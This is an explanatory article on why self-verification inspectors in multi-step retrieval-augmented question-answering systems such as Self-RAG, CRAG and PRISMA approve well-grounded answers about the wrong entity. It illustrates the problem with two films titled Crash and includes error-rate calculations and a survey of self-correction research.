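# Self-verification inspectors in multi-step retrieval pipelines: why they miss grounded answers that are wrong

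## How a multi-step retrieval system checks its own answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called a retriever fetches passages from a collection such as Wikipedia, and a language model uses them to answer a question instead of relying only on what it learned in training. A basic RAG system searches once, before any reasoning starts. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) trace several weaknesses to that single search. The result depends on the user's first wording, which often leaves something out, and if the passages are noisy or incomplete, the system cannot search again for better ones.

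Some questions can't be answered with a single search, such as "In which city was the director of *Crash* born?" A page about the film will name the director but probably won't give the director's birthplace. A page about the director will give the birthplace, but finding that page requires knowing the name. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because it needs two or more linked facts, usually from different documents. The director is the bridge entity, meaning the person, work or place that one step finds and the next step needs. A multi-step system splits the question into subquestions that each ask for a single fact, here "Who directed *Crash*?" and then "Where was that person born?"

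When a system searches in steps, the second step inherits any errors from the first. Li, Wang and colleagues observe in *PAR2-RAG* that systems which alternate between searching and reasoning can commit too early to a path that misses the documents they need, while systems that set all their queries in advance cannot adapt when the evidence changes. Many designers have responded by adding an inspector, a language-model component that checks the retrieved evidence or a draft answer and can trigger a repair, such as a new search. The inspector typically checks whether the documents contain enough to answer the question and whether they support the answer, but a wrong answer can pass both checks.

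### How a supported answer can be wrong

Two well-known films are titled *Crash*. David Cronenberg, born in Toronto, directed the 1996 film, and Paul Haggis, born in London, Ontario, directed the 2004 film. Suppose the person asking has just watched Cronenberg's film, but the retriever returns an encyclopedia entry that names Haggis as the director of the 2004 film and a biography of Haggis that gives his birthplace. The system answers "London, Ontario".

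That answer is grounded, meaning that the retrieved documents support it. The documents are also sufficient, meaning that they contain enough to answer the question as worded. But the answer is incorrect, because a correct answer must respond to the question asked and be true of the entity the asker means. Here the intended entity is Cronenberg's film. Haggis's film is a rival entity, one that fits the same name but has a different answer. An inspector can read the documents accurately and still approve "London, Ontario", which is a false acceptance.

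Whether a better inspector could have caught the mistake depends on the question and documents it was given. If the question had specified "the 1996 film *Crash*", the date in the first document would have revealed the error. If the retriever had found biographies of both directors and the system had attributed Cronenberg's birthplace to Haggis, a careful reader of the two biographies would notice. That error would be a failure of entity binding, which means attaching a fact to the right entity among those the documents mention. But when the question gives only the title and all the documents are about Haggis, an inspector has no clue that the answer is wrong, except perhaps general knowledge of cinema from its training.

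### Self-RAG, CRAG and the grading of passages

An influential early design put the checks inside the model that writes the answer. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a single model to insert "reflection tokens" that grade its work as it writes. One token indicates whether to search at all. After a search, the model processes the passages separately and in parallel. It marks each passage as relevant or irrelevant to the question, drafts a sentence from it, and then marks the sentence as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported by that passage. A last token rates the sentence's usefulness from 1 to 5, based only on the question and the sentence.

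The markers then steer the choice between candidate sentences. Each candidate gets the score

f = p(sentence | question, passage, text so far) + Σ w_G · s_G

where G runs over relevance, support and usefulness. The term s_G is the probability that the model gives to the best marker of that type, divided by the total probability of all markers of that type, and w_G is a weight that the operator can set. Someone who cares most about factual accuracy can give support a heavy weight and let usefulness count for less.

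To teach the model these judgements, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 grade between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each type of marker. They then trained a smaller critic model to imitate the grades, and it matched GPT-4 over 90% of the time on most types. They used this critic to insert markers into the final model's training text.

In the *Crash* example, the entry on the 2004 film would get the highest rating on every marker. It is relevant to the question of who directed *Crash*, it fully supports the sentence "Paul Haggis directed *Crash*", and that sentence is a useful reply. None of the markers records which *Crash* the passage is about.

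*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), by Shi-Qi Yan and colleagues, moved the check into a separate, lightweight evaluator that runs before the system generates an answer. The system, known as CRAG, scores every retrieved document against the question on a scale from −1 to 1 and takes one of three actions. On PopQA, a benchmark of questions about single entities, the action is "Correct" if at least one document scores above 0.59, and the system trims the documents to their relevant parts and answers from them. If every document scores below −0.99, the action is "Incorrect", and the system discards the documents and searches the web. Otherwise the action is "Ambiguous", and the system combines both sources. The evaluator never checks the answer itself, so "Correct" applies only to the search results.

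*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) examines what drives the evaluator's scores. Yalavarthi rebuilt the system from open components and used SHAP, which divides a model's score among the pieces of text that produced it. When the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" was paired with Feilden's Wikipedia article, the token "Henry" raised the score by 0.150. When the same question was paired with a document about mitochondria, "Henry" lowered it by 0.280. Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator mainly matches names and makes little use of meaning. He looked at only nine examples, so this conclusion is tentative. If it holds, the evaluator would be unreliable in cases like *Crash*, where the name fits a rival entity just as well as the intended one.

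The reproduction also gives an idea of how reliable an approving verdict is. On 1,385 PopQA questions about little-known entities, the evaluator returned "Correct" for 754, and the system answered 78.1% of those correctly, leaving roughly 165 wrong answers. The small model that wrote the answers surely caused some of these errors, and Yalavarthi does not count how many involved a rival entity. The system did worst on questions about people's religion. "Correct" was the most common verdict on them, yet the system answered only 5.0% of all such questions correctly, apparently because the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer.

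Self-RAG and CRAG both grade passages one at a time. For a multi-hop question, every passage may be relevant while the evidence for one step is still missing. Later designs therefore assess the evidence as a set. *PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) uses three components: one splits the question into subquestions, another selects the relevant passages for each, and an "Adder" brings in evidence that the selection lacks.

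### PRISMA and its two inspectors

*PRISMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the evidence before producing each answer and checks the answer afterwards. They first posted the paper in January 2026 and revised it in November. PRISMA is unrelated to PRISM. The paper includes the complete prompts, so readers can see exactly what each inspector is instructed to let through, which makes PRISMA a good system to study in detail.

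PRISMA stands for Plan-Retrieve-Inspect-Solve-Memoize Architecture. All its trained components start from the same small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the system searches 21 million Wikipedia passages.

The Planner first splits the question into an ordered list of subquestions, with placeholders for answers the system does not have yet. For the example, it would write "Who directed *Crash*?" and "Where was [ANSWER_0] born?" Its prompt requires it to preserve all qualifiers, so if the asker wrote "the 1996 film", that phrase should still appear in the subquestions.

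The system then works through the subquestions in order. It fills in the placeholder, checks a cache of earlier answers, and calls the Retriever if the cache has nothing suitable. The Retriever collects 100 candidate passages by similarity of meaning, narrows them to 30 using a score weighted 65% on meaning and 35% on shared vocabulary, then re-ranks those and keeps the top ten.

The Context Inspector reads the original question, the current subquestion, the retrieved documents and the answers to earlier subquestions. Once this check passes or the inspector reaches its repair limit, the Solver writes an answer from the documents and cites them. The Reasoning Inspector then reads the original question, the subquestion, the documents, the Solver's reasoning and the extracted answer. Each inspector returns exactly one verdict, with a short explanation that guides the repair components.

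| Inspector | Verdict | Grounds for it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context Inspector | none | No clear fault in the subquestion; the key entity appears in the documents | The Solver answers |
| Context Inspector | subquestion | Wrong entity or constraint, unfilled placeholder, or dependence on an earlier refusal | A rewriter changes the subquestion; the system searches and inspects again |
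| Context Inspector | retrieval | No documents, or none that mentions the key entity | A rewriter changes the search query; new passages join the old ones, up to 25 by default; the inspector looks again |
| Reasoning Inspector | none | A document explicitly links the answer to the entity in the subquestion | The system stores the answer and moves on |
| Reasoning Inspector | reasoning | No explicit support, or support that concerns a different entity | If evidence seems to be missing, a new search and a new answer; if the fault persists, the Solver retries with the explanation in hand and the system keeps the better answer |
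| Reasoning Inspector | extraction | Surplus names, clauses or comments in the answer | The Solver retries with the explanation; the system keeps the better answer |

Liu and colleagues' first rule for both inspectors is to judge only from the documents, without outside knowledge. A small model's built-in knowledge is unreliable, and an inspector that relied on it could overrule good evidence or approve an answer that no evidence supports. But in the *Crash* case, only the knowledge that Cronenberg made a film of the same name might have raised a doubt, and the rule forbids the inspectors from using it.

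The Context Inspector's instructions set a lenient standard for evidence. It should report a retrieval failure only if there are no documents or if none of them mentions the key entity. If the documents mention the entity but lack the value the subquestion asks for, the inspector should return "none" and leave the Solver to reply "Not found in the documents". Liu and colleagues label this part of the prompt "be practical, avoid over-retrieval", and a stricter rule would require many extra searches. But the check is closer to a test of whether the right name appears somewhere in the documents than of whether they contain enough to answer the subquestion, so a page about either *Crash* would pass.

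The prompt is somewhat inconsistent on this point, since a few lines later it requires the needed fact to be explicitly present. The trained inspector does not always follow the lenient rule either. In one published run, it reported that the distance between two towns was missing, even though the documents mentioned both towns.

The instructions about faulty subquestions are lenient too. The Context Inspector may object only to "clear, unambiguous issues", which the prompt lists as a wrong entity, a wrong constraint, a wrong placeholder, or a subquestion that cannot lead back to the original question. The list does not include ambiguous subquestions, such as one that fits two films equally well. The rewriter is instructed to fix ambiguity, but it runs only after an inspector has objected.

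The Reasoning Inspector has a much stricter prompt. It must not default to "none" when unsure. It must find a document that explicitly states the answer and links it to the correct entity, and it must reject an answer that belongs to a different entity. If the documents mention several candidates, the chosen one must match the constraints in the question. These rules would catch a Solver that attributed Toronto to Haggis.

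They do not catch the wrong answer "London, Ontario". When the inspector sees that answer, the subquestion is "Where was Paul Haggis born?", and the biography explicitly links the birthplace to him. The inspector also receives the original question, but its task is to judge whether the answer fits the subquestion, which already contains the wrong bridge entity.

The inspectors' prompts can also conflict when the documents contain too little evidence. The Context Inspector lets such a subquestion through, expecting the Solver to decline to answer. The Reasoning Inspector must then treat "Not found in the documents" as an error, unless there are no documents or "none of the documents mention the key entity or the requested attribute". If the documents mention the entity but not the attribute, whether the refusal is accepted depends on how the model interprets that "or". The next line of the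 prompt also tells it to object if any document contains relevant evidence about the entity or the attribute. The system may therefore push the Solver to find an answer when it should have declined.

### What happens to an error after approval

PRISMA never revisits an answer it has accepted. Before each subquestion, a guard checks whether an earlier answer that the subquestion depends on was a refusal. If so, the system rewrites the subquestion or gives up. A wrong name passes the guard because it is not a refusal.

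The Context Inspector receives the earlier answers and could in principle flag "Paul Haggis" at the second step. Even then the repair would probably fail, because Liu and colleagues forbid the subquestion rewriter to introduce new entities or facts, and Cronenberg's name appears nowhere in the question. The query rewriter works under a similar ban. These bans are sensible because they keep the repair components from inventing things, but they also leave the system little chance of correcting a wrong bridge entity after the step that produced it.

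The cache can also carry a wrongly accepted answer from one question into another without further inspection. After the last check on each subquestion, the system stores the answer for reuse. In the efficiency tests, Liu and colleagues started with an empty cache, shared it across the whole run of questions and cleared it at the end. When a new subquestion meets a similarity threshold of 0.85 with a stored one, the system reuses the stored answer and skips the search, the Solver and both inspectors. This cut the average time per question by 29%. If the cache holds "Paul Haggis" for "Who directed *Crash*?", the next person to ask that question gets the same answer, and a subquestion that specifies the 1996 film might be similar enough to get it too. Liu and colleagues noticed a mild form of this problem in their first version, where accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points with the cache on.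 They attributed the loss mainly to near-duplicate subquestions whose stored answers missed "subtle entity or temporal constraints".

### How the inspector learned its job

Liu and colleagues trained the system in two stages, both using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and GRPO strengthens the ones that score above the group's average. In the first stage, they trained the Planner and the Solver separately. They rewarded the Solver for matching the benchmark's reference answer, called the gold answer, and for citing the right documents. They rewarded the Planner for producing the right number of subquestions and for meeting four criteria scored by a judge model, including disambiguation. The training therefore gives some attention to ambiguous questions through the Planner's reward.

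In the second stage they froze the Planner and the Solver and trained the inspector. A single model plays both inspecting roles, under different prompts. It needed examples of good verdicts, and these came from a much larger model, Qwen3-Max. Liu and colleagues ran the whole system with Qwen3-Max in the inspector's place and compared each final answer with the gold answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. They kept only the questions on which the two were identical. In their notation, with φ for the clean-up of the text, â(x) for the system's answer to question x and a*(x) for the gold answer, the surviving questions are

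X⁺ = { x : φ(â(x)) = φ(a*(x)) }

For each of these, Qwen3-Max supplied an audit label, consisting of the verdict the inspector should return and an explanation. The resulting set had 8,141 prompts. In the reward, agreement with the label had a weight of 2.0, while correct formatting and suitable length had weights of 0.5 each.

Liu and colleagues decided against rewarding the inspector directly for correct final answers because the final answer is a noisy measure of the inspector's work. An inspector can identify a fault correctly and the system can still fail, for instance because the missing passage is not in the collection. That is a good reason to train on verdicts, but it does not by itself require discarding the failed runs.

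If Qwen3-Max approved a wrong answer and this made the final answer wrong, the run failed the comparison and the filter removed it. The inspector's examples therefore included no runs in which a false acceptance had spoiled the final answer. They did include mistakes that Qwen3-Max caught and the system corrected, some of which may well have involved confused entities. The gap matters for grounded wrong answers because the missing examples are the most persuasive errors, those that got past a far larger model.

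Keeping the failed runs would not have solved this and might have made it worse, because Qwen3-Max's mistaken approvals would have entered the training set as verdicts to imitate. Someone would have had to correct them first, most obviously by comparing each step of a failed run with the gold answer to its subquestion. Liu and colleagues did not do this. Their labeling formula gives Qwen3-Max the question and the record of the run, but not the gold answer. Their "gold" error label is therefore a larger model's opinion about the same evidence, and the inspector was rewarded for agreeing with it.

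For an ambiguous question, the filter may even train the inspector to make the wrong decision. If the training questions included the one about *Crash* and the retriever found only documents about Haggis, the filter would have removed the run with a gold answer of Toronto and kept it with a gold answer of London, Ontario. The kept run would most likely have had the label "none" at every step, so the inspector would have learned that it was right to accept the first *Crash* retrieved.

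## What a checker can and cannot infer from its inputs

An inspector works from the question, the subquestion, the documents, the proposed answer and whatever its model learned in training, which is the same for every asker. If correctness depends on something else, such as which film the asker has just watched, that fact can affect the verdict only if the inputs contain some evidence of it. A more capable model can make better use of its inputs, but it cannot use information they do not contain.

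### One set of inputs, two intentions

Suppose 100 people type "In which city was the director of *Crash* born?" Seventy of them mean Paul Haggis's 2004 film and 30 mean David Cronenberg's 1996 film. The retriever returns the same documents about Haggis and the system answers "London, Ontario" every time, so the inspector receives 100 identical inputs. It will either accept a wrong answer for 30 people or reject a correct one for 70.

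Let p be the chance that the answer fits the asker's intention, given everything the inspector can see. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − p and rejecting is a mistake with probability p, so the lowest possible error rate is

min(p, 1 − p)

which is 30% here. Random verdicts do not help. An inspector that accepts with probability t errs at the rate t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p, a weighted average of the two fixed policies, and an average cannot be lower than the smaller of its parts. If the inspector accepted 70% of the time to match the mix of askers, it would make 42 mistakes instead of 30.

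The inspector with the fewest errors thus approves "London, Ontario" for everyone, including the 30 people who wanted Toronto. A designer who considers a false acceptance k times as bad as rejecting a right answer would do better to reject it for everyone once k exceeds p/(1 − p), or about 2.3 here. But then 70 people lose a right answer, and the inspector is no better at telling the two groups apart.

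*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves a general limit on deterministic verifiers that see only the input and the output. The correctness of an output may depend on context missing from the input, which the paper divides into a resolvable part, C_r, and an unresolvable part, C_u. If C_u affects which outputs are correct, such a verifier cannot be perfectly accurate, because it accepts the same outputs for a given input whatever C_u is. C_r, by contrast, works like a certificate in complexity theory, which is information that makes an answer easy to check even when the answer is hard to find.

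The limit holds only when the inputs are identical, and people often give clues about what they mean. Suppose 20 of the 30 people who mean the 1996 film said earlier in the conversation that they were watching all of Cronenberg's films. An inspector that receives the whole conversation can reject the answer for those 20, which reduces its errors from 30 to 10. More generally, the lowest possible error is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over the inputs that occur. Giving an inspector more information can lower this figure but never raise it.

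### Where the missing information is

Grounded wrong answers have at least three causes, and they differ in where someone would have to look for the missing information.

Sometimes the question identifies the intended entity, but a subquestion or a check drops the identifier. For example, the Planner may turn a question about "the 1996 film *Crash*" into "Who directed *Crash*?" The year is still in the original question, so an inspector that has both that question and a dated document can catch the error by comparing them. This kind of error occurred in a published run of PRISMA, the system with two inspectors. The question was in what year the writer of a book called *The First Blast of the Trumpet* died. The first step correctly identified the writer as John Knox, but the second subquestion included only his name, and the Solver gave the death year of another John Knox. The Reasoning Inspector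 had the book's title and documents about the right man, and Liu and colleagues report that it caught the mistake.

In other cases the retriever never found the documents about the intended entity. A question about "the film of Ballard's *Crash*" can only mean Cronenberg's film, which adapts J. G. Ballard's novel. If all the retrieved documents are about Haggis's *Crash* and none mentions where its story came from, an inspector can detect that nothing confirms the link to Ballard. This doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because documents about the right entity often omit the asker's description too. A strict inspector could reject every answer when the documents don't confirm that description, but it would also reject many right answers. To determine that this one is wrong, it needs another search or outside knowledge about Ballard.

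People who check claims against documents run into the same gap. The annotator instructions in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) list several kinds of ambiguity that can make a judgement debatable. For example, if the claim gives a person's full name and the document does not, the annotator cannot be certain from the text that both refer to the same person.

Finally, the question itself may fit several entities, as "the director of *Crash*" does. More documents might reveal that there are two films, but only the asker can say which one they meant. Liu and colleagues attribute one of PRISMA's failures to this kind of ambiguity. The question asked whom the actor who played "the main character" in *The Godfather Part III* had married. The system chose Al Pacino, but the intended actor was supposedly Andy Garcia. The phrase is arguably ambiguous, but the case is a muddled example. The gold answer,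 Eleanor Coppola, was the wife of the film's director, so choosing the other actor would not have produced it. The system's final answer, Diane Keaton, also contradicted the documents, which stated that Pacino had never married. An inspector could have caught that error without knowing which actor the asker meant.

The difference between missing documents and an ambiguous question also appears in Mishra and colleagues' formal model of multi-step retrieval, a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, a system cannot see the true state of the world and learns about it through its actions. Here the hidden state is the required knowledge in the document collection, and the system can retrieve, reason, use a tool or stop. Each retrieval reveals more of the collection, so the system can make up for missing documents by retrieving again. But the hidden state does not include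 the asker's intention, and the system cannot ask the user a question unless a designer counts the user as a tool.

*The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) describes a verifier that can send a question back to the asker, which neither of PRISMA's inspectors has a verdict for. The verifier reads descriptions of operations-research problems, such as planning and scheduling tasks, in which the user may have made mistakes. It sees only the description, not the system's output. It must return "ACCEPT" if the text supports exactly one correction for every issue that matters to the model, and "CLARIFY" if an issue has several "materially different" corrections or depends on information that the description lacks.

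The word "materially" matters because some ambiguities are harmless. Two films titled *Crash* have directors born in Canada, so a question about the director's country of birth has the same answer for either film. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers are therefore an unreliable guide to ambiguity, and that a system should instead list the question's plausible interpretations and assess those directly.

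A system also cannot rely on the Solver to express uncertainty when a question is ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often pick an arbitrary reading and answer with apparent confidence. Gemma-3-12b-Instruct's uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions it answered incorrectly. Asking a model the same question several times and checking for different answers did not reliably help, since a model that picks the same reading each time will give consistent answers. Some models did better when they had to state their uncertainty in words, so they have some ability to notice ambiguity.

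### How much an approval is worth

Even when the inputs contain the information needed to catch an error, an inspector may miss it. How far an approval should reassure anyone depends on three rates. Let e be the share of the Solver's answers that are wrong, r the share of right answers that the inspector passes, and w the share of wrong answers that it passes. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

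f = e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·r)

If a Solver is wrong 30% of the time and an inspector passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the inspector passes 63 of the 70 right ones and 18 of the 30 wrong ones. Inspection therefore lowers the error rate from 30% to about 22% (18 of the 81 accepted answers), but it also rejects seven right ones. These rates are only illustrative, but the result happens to match Yalavarthi's reproduction of CRAG, in which about 22% of the answers that followed an approving verdict were wrong.

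The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. An approval multiplies them by r/w, which is 1.5 here, and gives 3.5 to 1. *Odds Law* (2026) explains that further checks multiply the odds again if each adds independent evidence. A second approval, from a check with the same rates, would raise the odds to 5.25 to 1 and lower the share of wrong answers to 16%.

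An approval is no evidence that an answer is right when r/w equals 1. This happens in the *Crash* example because the inspector receives the same inputs whether the user meant Haggis's film or Cronenberg's, so it approves "London, Ontario" at the same rate in both cases.

A 60% pass rate for wrong answers can therefore be an average over two different groups. Suppose 18 of the 30 wrong answers come with inputs that look just like those of right answers, and 90% of them pass. The other 12 contain visible faults, and 15% of them pass. That gives 18 false acceptances, about 16 of them from the indistinguishable group. An inspector that caught every visible fault would reduce the share of wrong answers among those accepted only from 22.2% to 20.5%. Adding a second inspector with the same pass rates as the first would reduce it to 20.8%, even if the two made their mistakes independently within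 each group. The share would fall to 16% if every wrong answer had the same 60% chance of passing each check.

*Odds Law* states the general limit as an information ceiling. Let C be whether the answer is correct and Z all the evidence that the inspectors can see. Then

I(C; verdicts) ≤ I(C; Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. However many inspectors reread the same evidence, their combined decision cannot be more reliable than the best possible decision from that evidence.

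*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) derives a similar floor on the error rate for groups of critics. If a share α of claims is wrong, and a share c of those errors lies in a blind spot all the critics share, adding more critics of the same kind cannot reduce the rate of surviving errors below αc. With 30% of answers wrong and 60% of those errors in the blind spot, at least 18 of every 100 answers are wrong and go uncaught. Reducing that number requires something from outside the group, such as new evidence, a different tool or a human expert.

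### How missed errors accumulate over hops

In a multi-hop question, the inspector can miss an error at any hop. If a fraction f of accepted answers is wrong at each hop, errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong, then a chain of n accepted answers is right with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The table uses the illustrative rates from above.

| Hops | Chain right without an inspector | Chain right after passing every check |
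|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% |
| 2 | 49% | 60% |
| 3 | 34% | 47% |
| 4 | 24% | 37% |

The inspector helps at every chain length, but by the third hop more than half of the fully approved chains contain an error. The calculation leaves out repairs, which would lower that share if they succeeded.

PRISMA's results on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions with two to four hops, show a similar decline. Its final answer exactly matched the gold answer on 41.1% of two-hop questions, 26.9% of three-hop questions and 5.6% of four-hop questions. A constant success rate of about 64% per hop would explain the first two figures but predict roughly 17% at four hops, much higher than the actual result, although there were only about 90 four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to retrieval, where the chances of finding the evidence for each hop also multiply. The decline thus reflects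 missing evidence as well as errors that the inspectors accepted.

Each later subquestion contains the earlier answer, so each later check is valid only relative to that answer. A longer chain therefore does not necessarily give the system more chances to catch an early mistake. In the *Crash* example, the final answer would be wrong even if the inspector were infallible at the second hop.

A later step can expose an earlier error if the wrong entity leads to a conflict with the original question. This arguably happened in the *Godfather* case, where the question assumed that the actor had a spouse but the documents stated that Pacino had never married. That was a good reason to reconsider the choice of actor, but PRISMA does not reopen accepted answers, and the Solver named one of Pacino's former partners.

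### Why inspectors share the Solver's mistakes

The table assumes that errors at different hops are independent. The 16% figure for a second check assumes that each inspector adds new evidence, which inspectors in real systems often don't do. In PRISMA, the Solver and the inspector started from the same small language model, and both read the retrieved documents. If those documents leave out Cronenberg, neither component can find him there. A confusing sentence that leads the Solver to attribute one man's birthplace to another may well confuse the inspector too. Two copies of one model are also likely to resolve an ambiguous name to the same famous person. The Reasoning Inspector reads the Solver's reasoning too, which supports the answer the inspector is supposed to judge.

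There is direct evidence that a checker is more likely to miss errors made by the same model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a "self-correction blind spot" that Tsui identified in 2025, in which a model may correct an error in a user's message but miss the identical error in its own earlier output. Moving the answer into a separate prompt does not necessarily solve this. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that they accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even in a fresh context that did not reveal who had written them.

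Using a different model for the inspector can reduce mistakes that come from shared training, but not those that come from shared documents. It also cannot help with an ambiguous question if neither model has information about what the asker meant.

### What research on self-correction has found

Researchers have also studied whether a model can improve an answer by reviewing it without new information, which is called intrinsic self-correction. Early results were mostly negative. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without external feedback. They also argued that studies should compare self-correction with simpler ways of using several responses, such as a majority vote. They viewed correction with outside help more favourably, citing work in which models used the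 results of running code, search engines or calculators.

Stechly and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they examined the limits of self-verification on reasoning and planning tasks. According to *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues also found that intrinsic self-correction often brings no improvement and can make performance worse. The *Self-Improvement* survey credits Kamoi and colleagues with identifying suitable tasks, reliable external feedback and large-scale fine-tuning as the factors that make correction effective.

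Self-correction can do harm because a reviewer may spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones. Liu and colleagues write the balance as an equation, which in words is

final accuracy = initial accuracy + (share wrong × share of those repaired) − (share right × share of those spoiled)

In a test of 500 questions, recovery after inspection repaired 13 answers and spoiled two. The Solver's low accuracy favored this result, since it had started with 358 wrong answers that could be repaired and only 142 right ones that could be spoiled. A net gain is harder to achieve with a more accurate Solver. If the Solver is right 90% of the time, the repair rate for wrong answers must be more than nine times the spoiling rate for right ones.

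This difficulty persisted in 2026. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) measured the share of wrong answers that models flagged for correction and the share of right answers that they left alone. It found a trade-off between the two, and the models often changed right answers over repeated rounds of review. The paper tested correction based on a single verdict, and on whether any, most or all of several verdicts reported an error. Correction that relied on the models' own verdicts still usually spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones.

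Stronger models may also leave behind errors that are harder to repair. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li from the same year, which found that weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reported a compatible result on difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker of the three, than in that of the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions.

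The biggest change since 2023 is that researchers now train models specifically to check their work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), this training made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions, and the improvement extended to judging another model's solutions. The trained models were also better at finding and correcting errors mid-reasoning than models trained only to produce solutions.

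The design of the check matters too. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem, filtered them, and was trained on the ones it accepted. Filtering with a simple prompt about correctness improved the model, but a sequence of separate checks for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and correctness improved it substantially more. The 2023 results therefore do not prove that models cannot usefully check themselves.

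But the gains come from mathematics, where the problem statement normally determines the right answer. A checker that misses a mathematical error has usually failed to use information it already has, so better training can help. Training should also help when a subquestion drops an identifier that the original question contains. It cannot help in the same way when the inputs are compatible with two different answers.

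*Grading the Graders* (2026) examines a formal proof-checking scheme that uses Lean, a programming language whose core program can verify every step of a proof. A language model writes the statements that Lean checks. If the model mistranslates the original problem, Lean can correctly certify a valid proof of the wrong statement, much as an inspector can correctly confirm the birthplace of the wrong director.

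### The case for inspectors

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Finding the right director among millions of passages may take several queries, while confirming a proposed name may take one sentence in one document. The gap does not exist for every task. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* points out that detecting some false claims takes essentially the same expertise as producing the right answer. But comparing a title and a year in a question with those in a document is one of the easiest kinds of check. This is a strong argument for using inspectors to catch dropped identifiers, and the recent progress in training makes it stronger.

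An inspector can also order a new search instead of accepting the evidence it starts with. The search gives the system new information, which may allow any inspector to infer more. The work with external tools that Huang and colleagues cite supports this, as do PRISMA's retrieval figures. Letting the Context Inspector order further searches raised retrieval recall, the share of needed evidence the system finds, from 45.8% to 50.8% on MuSiQue. An inspector of this kind can in principle solve the problem of missing documents.

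An inspector normally triggers a new search when it detects a gap, and a well-supported answer about a rival entity may leave no gap to detect. The new query can also repeat the original mistake. Once "Paul Haggis" is in the subquestion, further searches will mostly return more documents about Paul Haggis. To catch such errors reliably, the system would have to search for rival entities before there was any sign that the answer was wrong, which would add a search even for the many questions that have no rival.

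Such a search would also help somewhat with ambiguous questions. If it found both films, the inspector could detect that the question fits either one. The system could then ask which film the asker meant, or give both birthplaces and label each with its film. The limit of min(p, 1 − p) would no longer apply, because the inspector would not have to accept or reject a single answer for all askers. But if the system must give one city, it cannot determine from Wikipedia which of the 100 askers had just watched Cronenberg's film.

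## Experiments on judging whether the evidence is sufficient

Results on how well language models judge sufficiency depend on what each experiment counts as sufficient. Earlier studies mostly asked whether retrieved documents were relevant, which could mean anything from stating the answer to sharing a topic with the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced relevance with a more exact criterion, which later experiments have adopted, modified and retested.

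### What counts as sufficient

Joren and colleagues define a set of documents C as sufficient for a question Q if some answer is "a plausible answer to the question Q given the information in C". Plausible only means that it could answer the question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location. They explicitly allow for the answer in the documents to be wrong, because a working system has no gold answer to compare with and the gold answers in benchmarks are sometimes wrong.

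Evidence about a rival entity can therefore count as sufficient. In the *Crash* example, the pages about Haggis and his film yield "London, Ontario", a plausible birthplace. Joren and colleagues note that when two people share a name, the gold answer may concern one of them while the documents describe the other. The documents are then still sufficient, even though they don't support the gold answer.

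Their remarks on ambiguity complicate the definition. If a question is ambiguous, the documents must resolve the ambiguity and answer the resulting question. Their example is "What sport does Mia play?", with documents about a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They count these documents as sufficient because the documents give the answer for each Mia. By the same reasoning, dated pages about both *Crash* films would be sufficient, although the system still could not determine which film the asker meant. Pages about Haggis alone are harder to classify. On a strict reading they are insufficient because they don't establish which film the question is about, but a checker would need information that another film exists to apply that rule.

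*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026), which covers long-term conversational memory, uses a stricter test. Its judges see the reference answer and decide whether the evidence supports all of it. If the reference answer were Toronto, the pages about Haggis would fail. The test works for scoring a system afterwards, but an inspector in a running system has no reference answer.

### What the automatic rater's accuracy measures

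Joren and colleagues automated the check by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the questions it would need to settle, answer them and then give a verdict. They tested this rater on 115 pairs of questions and documents that people had labeled by hand. The set was deliberately difficult, and the insufficient documents often mentioned an entity from the question. The rater agreed with the human labels on 93.0% of the pairs when the prompt included one worked example, and on 87.0% without it. Checking whether the gold answer appeared in the documents agreed with the labels on 80.9%.

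The 93% figure shows that the rater applies the definition well, but not that it can detect a wrong entity. The people who labeled the pairs followed the same definition and did not use the gold answers, so they could properly have labeled a page about a namesake as sufficient. A rater that approved the page would then have been marked correct. The prompt includes an instruction to consider assumptions implicit in the question, which might lead the rater to consider which *Crash* the asker meant, but no instruction to look for other entities with the same name.

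The same hand-labeled set shows what models do with sufficient and insufficient documents. The table gives percentages of each group.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
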